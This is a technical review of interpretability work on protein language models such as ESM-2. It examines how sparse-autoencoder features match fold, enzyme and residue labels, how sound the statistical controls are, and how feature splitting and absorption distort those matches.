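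$$\mathrm{RMSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert a_i-b_i\rVert^2}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the positions of the $i$th pair of atoms after the rotation. A small value means that the regions have nearly the same shape.

Comparing structures can provide evidence that a sequence search would miss. *CATHe2*, a method for assigning domains to CATH superfamilies, notes that most pairs of proteins with similar structures have very little sequence similarity. If a feature activates on two such proteins and the active regions have the same shape, the activation is less likely to be a random error. But a short region with a common shape can occur in many folds, so a local match may still come from a broad feature. Assigning a topology label requires comparing the whole domain, or finding a region distinctive enough to identify the topology.

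Silberg and colleagues report at least 491 missing CATH topology annotations. These are proposals about a protein's fold, which structural comparison is well suited to check. They don't establish what the proteins do, because proteins with the same fold can have different functions.

Silberg and colleagues also looked at metagenomic proteins, whose sequences come from DNA collected in places such as soil or seawater, often from organisms that nobody has grown in a laboratory. Of the 10,240 features, 615 (6%) activated on regions with consistently similar structures in unannotated metagenomic proteins. They used these features to match at least 8,077 metagenomic proteins to characterised ones. The other 94% may still be meaningful. For instance, a feature for one amino acid could activate reliably in regions of every shape.

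Once the features have descriptions, this search, unlike BLAST, takes the same time however large the database is, because the computer only needs to run a new protein through the model and look up its active features. The features responsible for a match also come with structural and functional information.

*CATHe*, the predecessor of CATHe2, gives some idea of how reliable such matches might be. It used language-model representations and a neural network to assign CATH labels to 4.62 million unlabelled domains, keeping only predictions with an expected error rate below 0.5%. For a subset of human domains, comparing predicted structures with those of the assigned superfamilies supported 90.86% of the labels. The unsupported 9% is far above the expected error rate, though it may include correct labels with poorly predicted structures.

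Structural evidence isn't always independent either. *CATH* (Sillitoe, Dawson and colleagues, 2018) reported 434,857 domains classified from structures and over 95 million predicted from sequences. A feature that agrees with a predicted label may reflect the same sequence pattern that the program used to assign the label. Predicted structures can cause a similar problem, because some programs, such as ESMFold, predict them from ESM-2's own representations. If ESM-2 represented a non-kinase as a kinase, ESMFold might predict a kinase-like structure, which would then seem to confirm the feature. An experimentally determined structure would avoid this problem.

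### Predicting enzyme function from ESMC features

Features may also help with proteins whose function is unknown. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues predicted enzyme function from features of a protein language model with 6 billion parameters. They don't state how this version of ESMC was trained. It probably used masked training, since Wang, Sharma and Li treated a model of the same name as a masked one in their work on mutual information.

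The labels were Enzyme Commission (EC) numbers, which are hierarchical like CATH codes but classify reactions instead of shapes. Trypsin is 3.4.21.4, where 3 stands for hydrolases (enzymes that use water to break bonds), 3.4 for hydrolases that act on peptide bonds, and 3.4.21 for those that cut inside the chain using a serine. Hu and colleagues tried to predict the first three numbers for 4,868 bacterial and archaeal enzymes from Swiss-Prot. These enzymes belonged to 161 groups at this level.

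At each residue, exactly 64 of the autoencoder's 16,384 features are active. Hu and colleagues averaged the activations over each protein and kept either the averages or a list of the 64 strongest features. They trained a linear classifier on 3,894 proteins and tested it on the other 974. One baseline used the same kind of classifier on 3-mers (runs of three amino acids). The other used BLASTp, the protein version of BLAST, to find similar proteins and copied their EC numbers.

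| Method | First guess correct (%) | Correct answer in top five (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3-mers | 57.3 | 68.8 |
| BLASTp | 80.5 | 82.7 |
| 64 strongest features | 78.9 | 88.5 |
| Average activations | 83.4 | 89.9 |
| Both kinds of feature data | 85.6 | 90.5 |

BLASTp found no similar training protein for 123 of the test proteins, which count as failures in its scores. For the remaining 851, its first prediction was correct about 92% of the time, and its top five included the correct answer about 95% of the time. The top-five figure for the 64 strongest features on the same proteins was about 92%. The features' advantage in the overall top-five score therefore came from the proteins without a BLASTp match, where they reached 62.1%. This suggests that features could supplement BLASTp. Without a 3-mer score for the same 123 proteins, though, it's hard to tell how much of the 62.1% depends on the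 language model.

Hu and colleagues also report accuracy by sequence similarity, but these results don't match the overall accuracy. If we weight them by the stated number of proteins in each group, the 64 strongest features have a top-five accuracy of about 71%, not the 88.5% reported overall. So the breakdown is a weak basis for claims about unfamiliar proteins.

In a harder test, Hu and colleagues removed one of the 60 largest groups from the training data and asked the classifier to predict only the first EC number of the enzymes in it. The classifier was right 47.7% of the time using the features and 26.6% using 3-mers. They compare these results with 14.3% for random guessing among seven classes. Hydrolases make up 23% of the whole benchmark, so always guessing the most common class might be a tougher baseline. The removed enzymes may also have relatives in other groups of the same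 class, and a comparison with BLASTp would show how much those relatives help.

None of these tests shows that a feature means what its description says. GPT-5 agents wrote the descriptions, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they may contain errors. The description of the most informative feature for hydrolases mentions a catalytic triad, three residues that work together to break a bond. But averaging over the protein discards the positions where the feature was active, so the classifier would do equally well if the feature activated on some other part of the same enzymes. One could test the description by checking whether the feature activates on or near the three residues, then whether its activation drops when one of them is changed.

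This feature's mutual information with enzyme class is only 0.025, but features that detect narrower groups always score low on such a broad label. A feature that marked exactly one tenth of the hydrolases and nothing else would score about 0.034 in natural-logarithm units. The low value is therefore compatible with a precise feature for one family of hydrolases, though it doesn't prove that the feature detects one.

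Hu and colleagues also list 169,859 groups of poorly characterised proteins that may be enzymes. They found these by searching the names of known sequence domains for words such as "hydrolase" and "kinase", so the list isn't evidence that the features can discover enzymes. They haven't tested any of the candidates experimentally.

### Features that mutations silence

*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* (ICML 2026) compares features with measurements from deep mutational scanning, in which biologists make a large number of variants of a protein and measure how well each one works. Many of these are missense variants, which replace one amino acid with another.

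The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2's representations of unmutated proteins and matched the features with labels such as "kinase domain" and "ATP binding site". They then ran the variants through the model and counted the positions where a matched feature was less active than in the original protein. For example, a feature might be active at 100 positions in the original protein. If one variant lowers it at 3 of them and another at 60, the method predicts that the second variant does more damage. They did not use mutational-scanning data to train the autoencoders.

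Variants that silenced more positions tended to lose more function in the experiments. In five assays of kinase activity, the silencing was concentrated in subdomain IX, a region whose disruption was already known to seriously impair kinases. This evidence is less circular than a match with InterPro, because the assays measure what the protein does instead of how closely its sequence resembles others.

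But it doesn't show that the "kinase domain" feature represents kinase activity. Protein language models are already good at predicting harmful variants, partly because they tend to assign low probability to harmful substitutions. An unlikely substitution might weaken many features at once, including some unrelated to kinases. A good control would count silenced positions for unrelated features with similar activation levels. If these counts predicted the damage equally well, the kinase label would add nothing to the explanation.

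Biologists could also test the binding sites that Simon and Zou proposed by mutating a residue at one of these sites in one of the unannotated glycosyltransferases and measuring whether the protein still binds UDP-GlcNAc. Almost any damaging mutation can reduce binding by making the protein unstable, so they could also mutate nearby residues to see whether the effect is specific to the proposed site.

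## Several features under one protein label: local shape and amino-acid identity

Few curated labels describe the inside of a domain, so labels can't always show whether features that match the same label are near-duplicates or, like the kinase features, mark different parts of a domain. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that researchers have systematically characterised the sequence patterns of whole domains but often don't know what individual residues contribute to a domain's stability, catalysis or binding.

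Silberg and colleagues searched the literature case by case, with the help of a language model, and found a more specific subdomain for six of eight features. Setlur and colleagues developed an automatic alternative, which tests whether a protein's local shape predicts where a feature is active.

### Predicting a feature from the shape of the backbone

Setlur and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on three layers of the smallest ESM-2 model and ran them on 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins. To limit close relatives in the sample, they grouped similar sequences and took at most one protein from each group. They downloaded each protein's predicted structure from the AlphaFold database and reduced it to a backbone of one carbon atom per residue.

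They described the surroundings of each residue with 44 numbers, based mainly on a 21-residue window (the residue itself and ten on either side). Most of these descriptors measure shape. For example, the curvature at residue $i$ is

$$\kappa_i = \lVert T_{i-1} \times T_i \rVert, \qquad T_i = \frac{c_{i+1}-c_{i-1}}{\lVert c_{i+1}-c_{i-1} \rVert}$$

where $c_i$ is the position of the residue's carbon atom and $T_i$ is the direction of the chain at that point. Curvature is 0 where the chain runs straight and 1 where it turns through a right angle. Other descriptors measure how much the chain twists, how flat the window is, and how many residues from elsewhere in the protein come within 8 or 12 ångströms of its centre. Five record which kinds of amino acid the window contains.

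For each feature, Setlur and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from these descriptors which residues activate the feature. The classifier adds up the outputs of 80 small decision trees. They trained it on up to 500 of the proteins that activate the feature most strongly, and counted a residue as active only if its activation was in the top fifth of the feature's non-zero activations.

They scored the classifier by the area under its precision-recall curve (PR-AUC). The curve plots precision against recall as the score cut-off for calling a residue active falls. A perfect classifier has an area of 1, and a random one has an area roughly equal to the share of residues that are active, here about 0.01.

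To test significance, they shuffled the active residues within each protein, recalculated the PR-AUC and repeated this 100 times. A feature was significantly associated with geometry if its real PR-AUC was higher than all or nearly all of the shuffled ones, after correcting for testing 10,240 features. They ran similar tests for InterPro labels, short sequence motifs and position in the sequence, such as the first ten residues or the final third.

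### One ATPase label, four features

In layer 4, four features received the same residue-level InterPro label, "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain". Setlur and colleagues compared where the four are active on one protein with this domain (UniProt accession Q15120).

| Feature | Where it is active in the domain |
|---|---|
| 6775 | First and last thirds of a helix-rich region at one end |
| 5508 | Middle third of the same region |
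| 9608 | Stretches connecting this region to a second helix-rich region |
| 8254 | The second helix-rich region |

The geometric classifier for each feature had a PR-AUC above 0.65. When a protein activated more than one of the features, the features shared no active residues in 80.6% of comparisons. They are not duplicates, and each is finer than the InterPro label.

Showing that they respond to four different shapes is harder. Setlur and colleagues compared the classifiers' importance vectors, which record how much each classifier relies on each descriptor. They called two features geometrically distinguishable if the cosine similarity of their vectors was below 0.5. The median similarity for the four ATPase features was 0.25. Across 578 InterPro families in layer 4, 77.5% of the features that shared a label were distinguishable by this test.

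Two classifiers can rely on different descriptors to recognise the same shape. Suppose one places 90% of its importance on contacts within 8 ångströms and 10% on contacts within 12, and another does the reverse. The cosine similarity of their importance scores is 0.18/0.82, or 0.22, although both may be detecting tightly packed regions. Cosine similarity can also miss a real difference between features. If one feature is active where the chain is straight and another where it bends sharply, both classifiers may rely entirely on curvature, which gives a similarity of 1. A useful baseline would be the similarity between two classifiers trained for the same feature on different proteins.

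Local shape may also predict where a feature is active only because the feature marks a fixed place in a family's fold. Related proteins have nearly the same shape at corresponding places, so shape would predict the feature's activity even if the feature responds to a conserved sequence there. The classifiers also learn only from proteins that activate the feature strongly, so they can indicate where it is active within those proteins, but not whether it would respond to the same shape elsewhere. Most proteins contain helices, and nothing suggests that feature 5508 is active on helices in general.

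Proteins from outside the curated database are a harder test. Feature 8518, which is active on two strand-rich stretches joined by a turn, had a PR-AUC of 0.62 on Swiss-Prot. It was also active on six metagenomic families, where the classifier trained on Swiss-Prot had a higher average PR-AUC of 0.73. But only 376 of the 10,240 features in layer 4 (3.7%) had a median PR-AUC above 0.5 on metagenomic proteins, and some of those proteins may be distant relatives of those in the training data.

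### Significance and predictive strength

Setlur and colleagues found significant associations for nearly all the features in layer 4.

| Compared with | Features with a significant association (%) |
|---|---|
| Local geometry | 92.8 |
| Position in the sequence | 79.2 |
| Sequence motif | 77.6 |
| InterPro label, by residue | 61.5 |
| InterPro label, by protein | 56.8 |
| At least one of these | 93.5 |

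An association can be significant and still predict very little, so these percentages don't show that geometry explains far more features than InterPro does. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 residues are active, and a classifier picks out 1,000 residues that include 50 of the active ones. Random selection would find about 10, with a standard deviation of about 3, so the result is about 13 standard deviations above chance. Yet 95% of the residues it picked are inactive.

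The permutation test can't distinguish this classifier from a nearly perfect one. With 100 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is normally 1/101, or about 0.01, and any classifier that beats every shuffle gets that value regardless of the margin.

PR-AUC separates strong associations from weak ones. Of the layer 4 features with a significant geometric association, 81.7% had a PR-AUC below 0.3, 12.2% were between 0.3 and 0.6, and 6% were above 0.6. Across all features in the layer, geometry predicts about 17% with a PR-AUC above 0.3. The shares above 0.3 were lower in layers 2 and 6. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge the difference between significance and strength, and concentrate on features above 0.3.

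PR-AUC is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Feature 1498 has a PR-AUC of 0.97 on one protein, where it is active on 182 residues. If that protein were 400 residues long, random guessing would score about 0.46. Another feature scores 0.70 on a protein where it is active on only 17 residues, which may be more impressive.

The coverage figures aren't directly comparable either. The geometric classifier can combine 44 descriptors to best fit the feature, while the InterPro test uses a single yes-or-no label. Chance scores also differ: when the test measures only which proteins activate a feature, shuffled data have a median F1 of about 0.5, which is much harder to beat than a chance PR-AUC of 0.01.

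### What the shuffling removes

Another weakness of the permutation test is that shuffling scatters a feature's active residues along the protein, when they often come in runs. Neighbouring residues also have similar local geometry, because the windows around them share 20 of their 21 positions. If one residue in a run has an unusual shape, the rest of the run probably does too.

Suppose an invented protein of 200 residues has a single 20-residue helix, and a feature is active on a run of ten residues whose position is unrelated to the helix. If the run is equally likely to start at any of the 191 possible positions, it has an 11 in 191 chance, or about 6%, of falling entirely inside the helix. If the ten active residues are instead scattered at random, the chance that all of them land in the helix is about one in 120 billion, which would make a fairly ordinary coincidence look almost impossible.

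Using more proteins makes the score more stable but doesn't correct the error. If each run of ten behaves like a single observation, the true chance variation in an average score is about $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.2, times the estimate from shuffled data, however many proteins there are. A test designed to give 5% false positives would then give roughly 30%.

Neuroscientists have had the same problem with brain recordings. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random. A standard test classified 42% of them as representing the value of an action, although they were unrelated to the task. The test also classified 42% of simulated neurons that did represent action values this way. For the random neurons, the figure would have been just under 10% if the trials had been independent. But both the firing rates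 and the values changed slowly, so they often rose or fell together by chance.

Associations tested against a faulty null model may still be real. In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) used null models that preserve slow changes, which reduced false positives in simulated data to about 5%. With these tests, they still found significant value signals in recordings from several rat brain areas, including parts of the striatum.

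A similar null model for proteins would slide the whole pattern of active residues along the sequence, which keeps the runs intact. Researchers could also pair one protein's activations with another's geometry, but the proteins would have to be unrelated. Shin and colleagues warn that swapping data between similar sessions can make a test too strict, and pairing related proteins that have the same domain in the same place would cause the same problem.

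Setlur and colleagues also checked whether their flexible classifiers were fitting noise. For layer 4, they retrained the classifiers on the shuffled data, and the number of significant features fell by only about 0.3%. This largely rules out overfitting, but the shuffled data still had scattered residues rather than runs of adjacent ones. The 92.8% figure is therefore weak evidence that features follow local shape. A PR-AUC of 0.65 on held-out proteins is much more convincing, because runs placed by chance would not keep matching the same shape across proteins.

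Another kind of null model uses features that should have no biological meaning. *RumiFold* applied its labelling rule to an untrained dictionary and labelled 1.1% of the features, compared with 13.7% for a trained dictionary. Simon and Zou's shuffled-weight control follows the same principle. Running the geometric test on such features would show how much of the 92.8% depends on what ESM-2 learned.

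### Amino acids among the geometric descriptors

The five amino-acid descriptors give the share of residues in the window that are glycine or proline, hydrophobic, charged, polar or aromatic. The method therefore uses amino-acid composition as well as geometry. For example, glycine and proline are very common in collagen, so their combined share might be enough to predict a feature for collagen-like repeats.

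Setlur and colleagues report that most classifiers with a PR-AUC above 0.3 depend very little on these five descriptors. The features may still respond to amino acids, however. The classifier's inputs don't include which amino acid is at the centre of the window or what order the others are in, so it may use shape as a substitute. Proline restricts how the backbone can bend, so a feature for proline might be partly predictable from curvature. To find out what shape adds, one could compare the geometric classifier with one that uses only the sequence in the window.

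The structures are also predictions from sequence. Setlur and colleagues repeated the analysis for seven proteins with experimentally determined structures and obtained similar scores, such as 0.703 with the AlphaFold structure and 0.699 with the experimental one. This agreement is reassuring, but seven proteins is a very small sample.

### Holding the amino acid fixed

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, Not Sequence*, tested whether features merely track amino-acid identity. They studied ESMFold, which passes ESM-2's representations through a folding trunk, a 48-block network that predicts the protein's structure. The trunk learns from errors in the predicted structure, not from masked residues, so its features are not products of masked language modelling in the same way as ESM-2's, although its input comes from a masked model, the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2.

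Liu and colleagues scored features by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen residue with a label has a higher activation than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. To remove the effect of amino-acid identity, they calculated AUROC separately for each type of amino acid in each protein and took the average:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\mathrm{within}}(f) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{(p,r)\in\mathcal{C}} \mathrm{AUROC}_{p,r}(f)$$

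Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of pairs of a protein $p$ and an amino acid $r$. For example, the score for asparagine compares labelled asparagines only with other asparagines in the same protein.

The control matters a great deal for N-linked glycosylation, the attachment of sugars to certain asparagines. A protein of 500 residues might have 20 asparagines, three of which carry sugars. A feature that is equally active on every asparagine and nowhere else has an ordinary AUROC of 0.98, because it ranks the three sites above all 480 residues that aren't asparagine. Within asparagines its AUROC is 0.5, because it is equally active on those with and without sugars.

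Liu and colleagues found a real feature much like this. For each label, they chose the feature with the best ordinary AUROC, then chose again using the controlled score. Both times, they selected features on one set of proteins and scored them on another.

| Label | Amino acid alone | Chosen by ordinary score: ordinary | Chosen by ordinary score: within type | Chosen by controlled score: ordinary | Chosen by controlled score: within type |
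|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glycosylation | 0.972 | 0.950 | 0.563 | 0.691 | 0.782 |
| Active site | 0.896 | 0.863 | 0.846 | 0.581 | 0.974 |
| Metal binding | 0.894 | 0.792 | 0.759 | 0.605 | 0.924 |
| Ligand binding | 0.673 | 0.771 | 0.747 | 0.540 | 0.761 |
| Signal peptide | 0.699 | 0.881 | 0.965 | 0.881 | 0.965 |

The first glycosylation feature scores 0.950, slightly below what the amino acid alone achieves, and falls to 0.563 when the amino acid is fixed, so it is almost entirely an asparagine detector. The second feature scores 0.782 with the amino acid fixed, so it carries information about which asparagines have sugars attached. For signal peptides, the short stretches that direct a protein to be exported, both methods chose the same feature.

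Features that do well under the control can be poor detectors on their own. The second active-site feature scores 0.974 when ranking sites among residues of the same type, but its ordinary score is only 0.581. The first feature would be better for finding active sites in a whole protein. The control measures what a feature adds beyond amino-acid identity.

A feature with a low controlled score can still be biologically correct. N-linked glycosylation requires asparagine, so recognising a site partly involves recognising the amino acid. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the control as a way to work out how much different factors contribute to a score, not as a pass-or-fail test.

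A high controlled score can also have a simple explanation. N-linked sites usually have serine or threonine two positions after the asparagine, and a feature that detected this would score above 0.5 without representing any structure. A feature could also score well by tracking location. For catalytic sites, distance from the centre of the protein alone gave an ordinary AUROC of 0.82. One feature had a controlled score of 0.87 on a large set of catalytic sites, but we would need to apply the same control to distance to know how much the feature adds.

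These single-residue results probably reflect the masked model more than the trunk. A probe on ESM-2's representations predicted active sites with an AUROC of 0.978, and adding the trunk's features raised this only to 0.984. For contacts between pairs of residues, adding them raised the AUROC from 0.636 to 0.954. When Liu and colleagues clustered the descriptions of the trunk's single-residue features, 13 of the 28 concepts were individual amino acids.

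### Removing a feature

As with BERT's attention heads, a close match to a label doesn't show what a protein model uses. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of methods for interpreting genetic variants, reports that up to 63% of strong attention weights in protein models connect residues that are close in three dimensions, against 1.3% expected by chance. It cautions, however, that the models may not rely on structure. To find out which sparse-autoencoder features a model needs for a task, Nainani, Reimer and colleagues adapt activation patching, a method that replaces activations inside the model.

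Setlur and colleagues tested feature 373, whose best geometric predictor is the distance along the sequence between residues that lie within 12 ångströms of each other. They reduced the feature in stages, from its normal level to zero, in the 20 proteins that activate it most strongly. The smallest ESM-2 can't produce a full structure, but it can predict which residues are in contact, so they took the corresponding measure from its predicted contact map. This measure changed steadily as they reduced the feature.

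This links the feature to predicted contacts, but the direction of the effect is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. The main text says that removing the feature made contacts between residues 13 to 48 positions apart less likely, while a figure caption says that contacts 25 to 48 positions apart became more likely.

In a larger experiment, Setlur and colleagues removed 200 features, one at a time, across 947 proteins. They report that a significant proportion changed the expected geometric measure more than control features that were active about as often. But two features that are active equally often can differ in how strongly they activate, and removing the stronger one would disturb the representation more, regardless of what it represented.

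Liu and colleagues removed a feature from one block of the trunk and measured the change in a later feature that seemed to depend on it. The effect was 56.6 times that of a control change of the same size. When the control change also pointed equally strongly towards the later feature, the ratio fell to 1.42, and the removal had the larger effect in 62% of cases. This is still evidence of a specific connection, but far more modest evidence than the first ratio suggests.

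### What would establish a subcategory

The four ATPase features are more specific than their label because they mark different residues, but this does not show that they represent four kinds of shape. If they do, a classifier given the amino acids around each residue, its position within the domain and the backbone structure should predict the features better than one given only the amino acids and position. If the two did equally well, there would be no reason to describe the features by their shape.

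The null model should also match the claim. Shuffling a feature's activations over the whole protein mostly tests whether they are concentrated in the ATPase domain, which the InterPro label already implies. To test whether they are concentrated in one part of the domain, researchers should slide the feature's runs of active residues along the domain and exclude the rest of the protein.

An intervention could then show whether ESM-2 uses the distinction. If it does, removing feature 5508 should mainly affect predicted contacts in the middle of the first helix-rich region, and removing feature 6775 should mainly affect those at its ends. Each effect should be larger than that of a control change of the same size and equally aligned with the contact prediction. If removing either feature disturbed the whole domain in the same way, the two features would still mark different places, but ESM-2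 might not process those places as different kinds of structure.

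## How the sparse autoencoder and the naming method change the match

The four ATPase features came from an autoencoder with 10,240 features. A smaller autoencoder might have had one feature for the whole domain, and a larger one might have had ten, with no change to ESM-2. Before we treat a finer feature as one of the model's own categories, we need to know how much of its fineness comes from the autoencoder. Much of the evidence on this comes from language models that predict text from left to right.

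### Feature splitting

Suppose a model represents every punctuation mark as a shared part plus a smaller part specific to that mark. An autoencoder with room for one punctuation feature can reconstruct the shared part, but will leave a small error on every comma and full stop. With room for three, it can use separate features for commas, full stops and question marks and reconstruct them all exactly. Only one feature is active at a time in both cases, so the sparsity penalty barely changes while the reconstruction error falls.

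Researchers call this feature splitting. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the punctuation example to point out that the general feature may disappear even if the general category is the one that affects the language model's behaviour.

Splitting a feature can lower its match with a label. Suppose a feature that matches the label "punctuation" perfectly splits into three, one each for commas, full stops and question marks. If commas are 50% of punctuation marks, full stops 40% and question marks 10%, the new features have recalls of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The best F1 drops from 1 to 0.67, although the language model is the same.

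Features in real dictionaries split in similar ways. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues about base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. A small dictionary had one feature for base64 text, while a larger one had three, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

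Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found separate features for tokens starting with "l" and "L" in Gemma 2, a left-to-right model from Google. They limited how many features a probe could use, and counted a label as split if allowing one more feature raised the probe's F1 by more than 0.03. F1 jumped for L when the probe could use two features instead of one, but hardly changed for N.

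The same test on the four ATPase features would show whether they cover the domain better together than separately, but not whether the division came from ESM-2 or the autoencoder.

### Feature absorption

In feature absorption, a general feature is inactive in some cases it should cover because a more specific feature is active instead. Chanin and colleagues found a Gemma 2 feature that is active on most tokens starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it is inactive on "short", where a feature for "short" and its variants is active.

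They then removed features one at a time and measured how strongly the model still preferred S as the first letter of "short". Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. But when they first removed the part of it that pointed in a probe's "starts with S" direction, removing the rest had no significant effect. The "short" feature evidently also carries the information about the first letter.

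The sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement. Suppose that the representation of "short" is the sum of two directions, $d_S$ and $d_{\text{short}}$, which have length 1 and are at right angles. With one feature per direction, both activations are 1 and the penalty is $2\lambda$. The autoencoder can instead point the second feature along the sum:

$$x = d_S + d_{\text{short}} = \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{d_S + d_{\text{short}}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

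A single activation of $\sqrt{2}$ now reconstructs the word exactly, and the penalty falls to about $1.41\lambda$. The general feature can stay at zero for "short" and activate only for the other words.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features, one of which was active 25% of the time and another 5%. When all four were independent, an autoencoder recovered them exactly. When the rarer feature could occur only together with the more common one, the autoencoder's version of the more common feature became inactive whenever the rarer one was present. That version's precision would still be 1, but its recall would fall to 0.20/0.25, or 0.8.

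Absorption can happen whenever one category implies another. *SAEBench* (2025) gives the example of a "mammal" feature that turns into "mammal except pig". Protein categories include many such pairs. For example, every trypsin is a peptidase. If a peptidase feature were inactive on trypsins because they had their own feature, a researcher might conclude from its lower recall that ESM-2 has no general peptidase category. A probe for peptidases could help to check that conclusion by showing whether ESM-2's representations of the missed trypsins still encode that they are peptidases.

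The sparsity setting affects the match even without a clear case of absorption. Gemma 2 autoencoders with few active features per token tended to have first-letter features with high precision and low recall, while those with many active features tended to have first-letter features with low precision and high recall. The first pattern is usually a sign that a feature is finer than the label, and the second that it is broader, but here both depend on a setting that the researcher chose.

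Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including some trained on Llama 3.2 and Qwen2, and found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. All of these language models are left-to-right. The calculation above depends only on the autoencoder's loss and on one category implying another, so we expect absorption in ESM-2 too, but we can't infer from these results how common it is there.

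### Whether there is one right dictionary

Leask and colleagues tested whether autoencoders always recover the same complete set of basic features, in which case researchers would only need a large enough dictionary. They studied two left-to-right models, using eight autoencoders for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2.

In one experiment, researchers added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the feature supplied information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rose, the feature duplicated information already there, and it could replace its counterparts in the smaller dictionary. The larger dictionaries contained features of both kinds. A Swiss-Prot label without a matching feature may therefore correspond to something that ESM-2 represents but a small dictionary leaves out.

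Some features in the larger dictionaries resembled several features in the smaller ones. Leask and colleagues explain this with an imaginary network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe every object, with two active at a time. With nine features, one for each combination, only one is active at a time, so the sparsity penalty favours the nine. If all the combinations are equally common, a "blue square" feature has a precision of 1 and a recall of one third against each of the labels "blue" and "square". The feature looks like a finer category, although the network represents only colours and shapes.

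To find such combinations in GPT-2, they trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. A feature for Einstein broke down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. They doubt that larger dictionaries will lead to a single correct set of features, and recommend trying several sizes to see which suits the task.

Dictionaries of the same size can differ as well. Parsan and colleagues cite work by Paulo and Belrose suggesting that autoencoders can learn different features even from the same data.

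An autoencoder can't reliably separate two subtypes unless the language model represents them differently, so a consistent split is evidence that the model distinguishes them in some way. It is weaker evidence that the model has a separate category for each, because the subtypes could be variations within one category that a smaller dictionary would have represented with a single feature. A feature that keeps appearing across dictionary sizes and training runs is a better candidate for one of the model's own categories.

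### Nested autoencoders on ESM-2

One way to preserve general features is to make part of the dictionary work without the rest. Parsan and colleagues did this for the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 with Matryoshka autoencoders, named after the Russian nesting dolls. One of their dictionaries has 10,240 features in four groups of roughly 20, 160, 1,280 and 8,780. It reconstructs each representation four times, from the first 20 features, the first 180, the first 1,460 and finally all of them. The main part of the loss adds up the errors:

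$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}^{(m)} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}^{(m)}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features, and $M$ contains the four sizes. The autoencoder keeps only the largest activations in each batch of residues and sets the others to zero, instead of penalising activations.

The first group has about 20 features to describe any residue in any protein, so it does best with features that are useful almost everywhere. A feature for one enzyme family would rarely help, so it is more likely to develop in a later group. Nesting also discourages absorption between features in different groups, but not between features in the same group. If "starts with S" were in the first group and "short" in the last, making the S feature inactive on "short" would increase the error of the first three reconstructions, which don't use the "short" feature.

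Separating their Swiss-Prot results by type of autoencoder doesn't show a clear benefit from nesting. The dictionaries in this comparison had 20,480 features.

| ESM-2 model and autoencoder | Labels matched, out of 476 | Feature–label matches | Matches per matched label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million parameters, ordinary | 95 | 844 | 8.9 |
| 8 million parameters, nested | 72 | 287 | 4.0 |
| 3 billion parameters, ordinary | 233 | 2,461 | 10.6 |
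| 3 billion parameters, nested | 233 | 2,677 | 11.5 |

If nesting reduced splitting, we would expect fewer features per label. The small model did have fewer with nesting, but the large model had slightly more. Scoring recall by domain also makes it hard to tell whether nested features are broader.

Parsan and colleagues don't report matches separately for each group, so the idea that general features come first rests mainly on the design. They give one example that fits this idea. A feature in the first group tracks the hydrophobicity of residues, a property of every protein. When they pushed ESM-2's last layer away from this feature, ESMFold predicted a structure for myoglobin with 31.5% more surface exposed to water. Randomly chosen features from each of the four groups had almost no effect on exposure.

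They also tested whether the reconstructions preserve the information ESMFold needs to predict structures. They kept only ESM-2's last layer, replaced it with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and compared the predicted backbones with experimental ones. The average difference was 3.2 ångströms, compared with 2.9 for the original layer and 15.1 with no ESM-2 representations. They tested 17 proteins, having excluded long ones and those that ESMFold predicted badly even without the reconstruction.

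Nested autoencoders kept reasonable accuracy with as few as 8 to 32 active features per residue. Parsan and colleagues write that nested autoencoders match or exceed ordinary ones at structure prediction, but they give no figures comparing the two for this task. The nested design and the best ordinary one performed similarly on amino-acid prediction. Nesting therefore seems to do little harm to performance in the larger model, but it hasn't been shown to make the features match curated labels better.

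### Family-specific and generic features

In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues sorted features by how closely they follow protein families. They used the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 and autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features active per residue.

For each feature, the researchers found the protein that activates it most strongly and looked up that protein's InterPro family. They then tested whether the feature's activation could predict which other proteins belong to the family. They chose the best of nine activation thresholds and calculated the final F1 score on held-out proteins. A feature counted as family-specific if its F1 was above 0.7.

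One family-specific feature is strongly active on the central helix of beta-lactamases, enzymes that break down penicillin and similar antibiotics, but only weakly active on similar helices in other proteins. It is therefore much narrower than the label "helix", and it marks only a small part of each beta-lactamase. A more generic feature is active on disordered regions, which have no fixed shape, in many protein families.

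However, a feature can also fail the test because it is too specific. A feature that is active on exactly half the members of a family and on no other proteins has an F1 of 0.67, just below the threshold, so it would be grouped with the disorder feature even though it is narrower than the family.

The number of family-specific features peaked in the early to middle layers and then declined. Each layer's dictionary had 4,096 features, so the share that were family-specific followed the same pattern.

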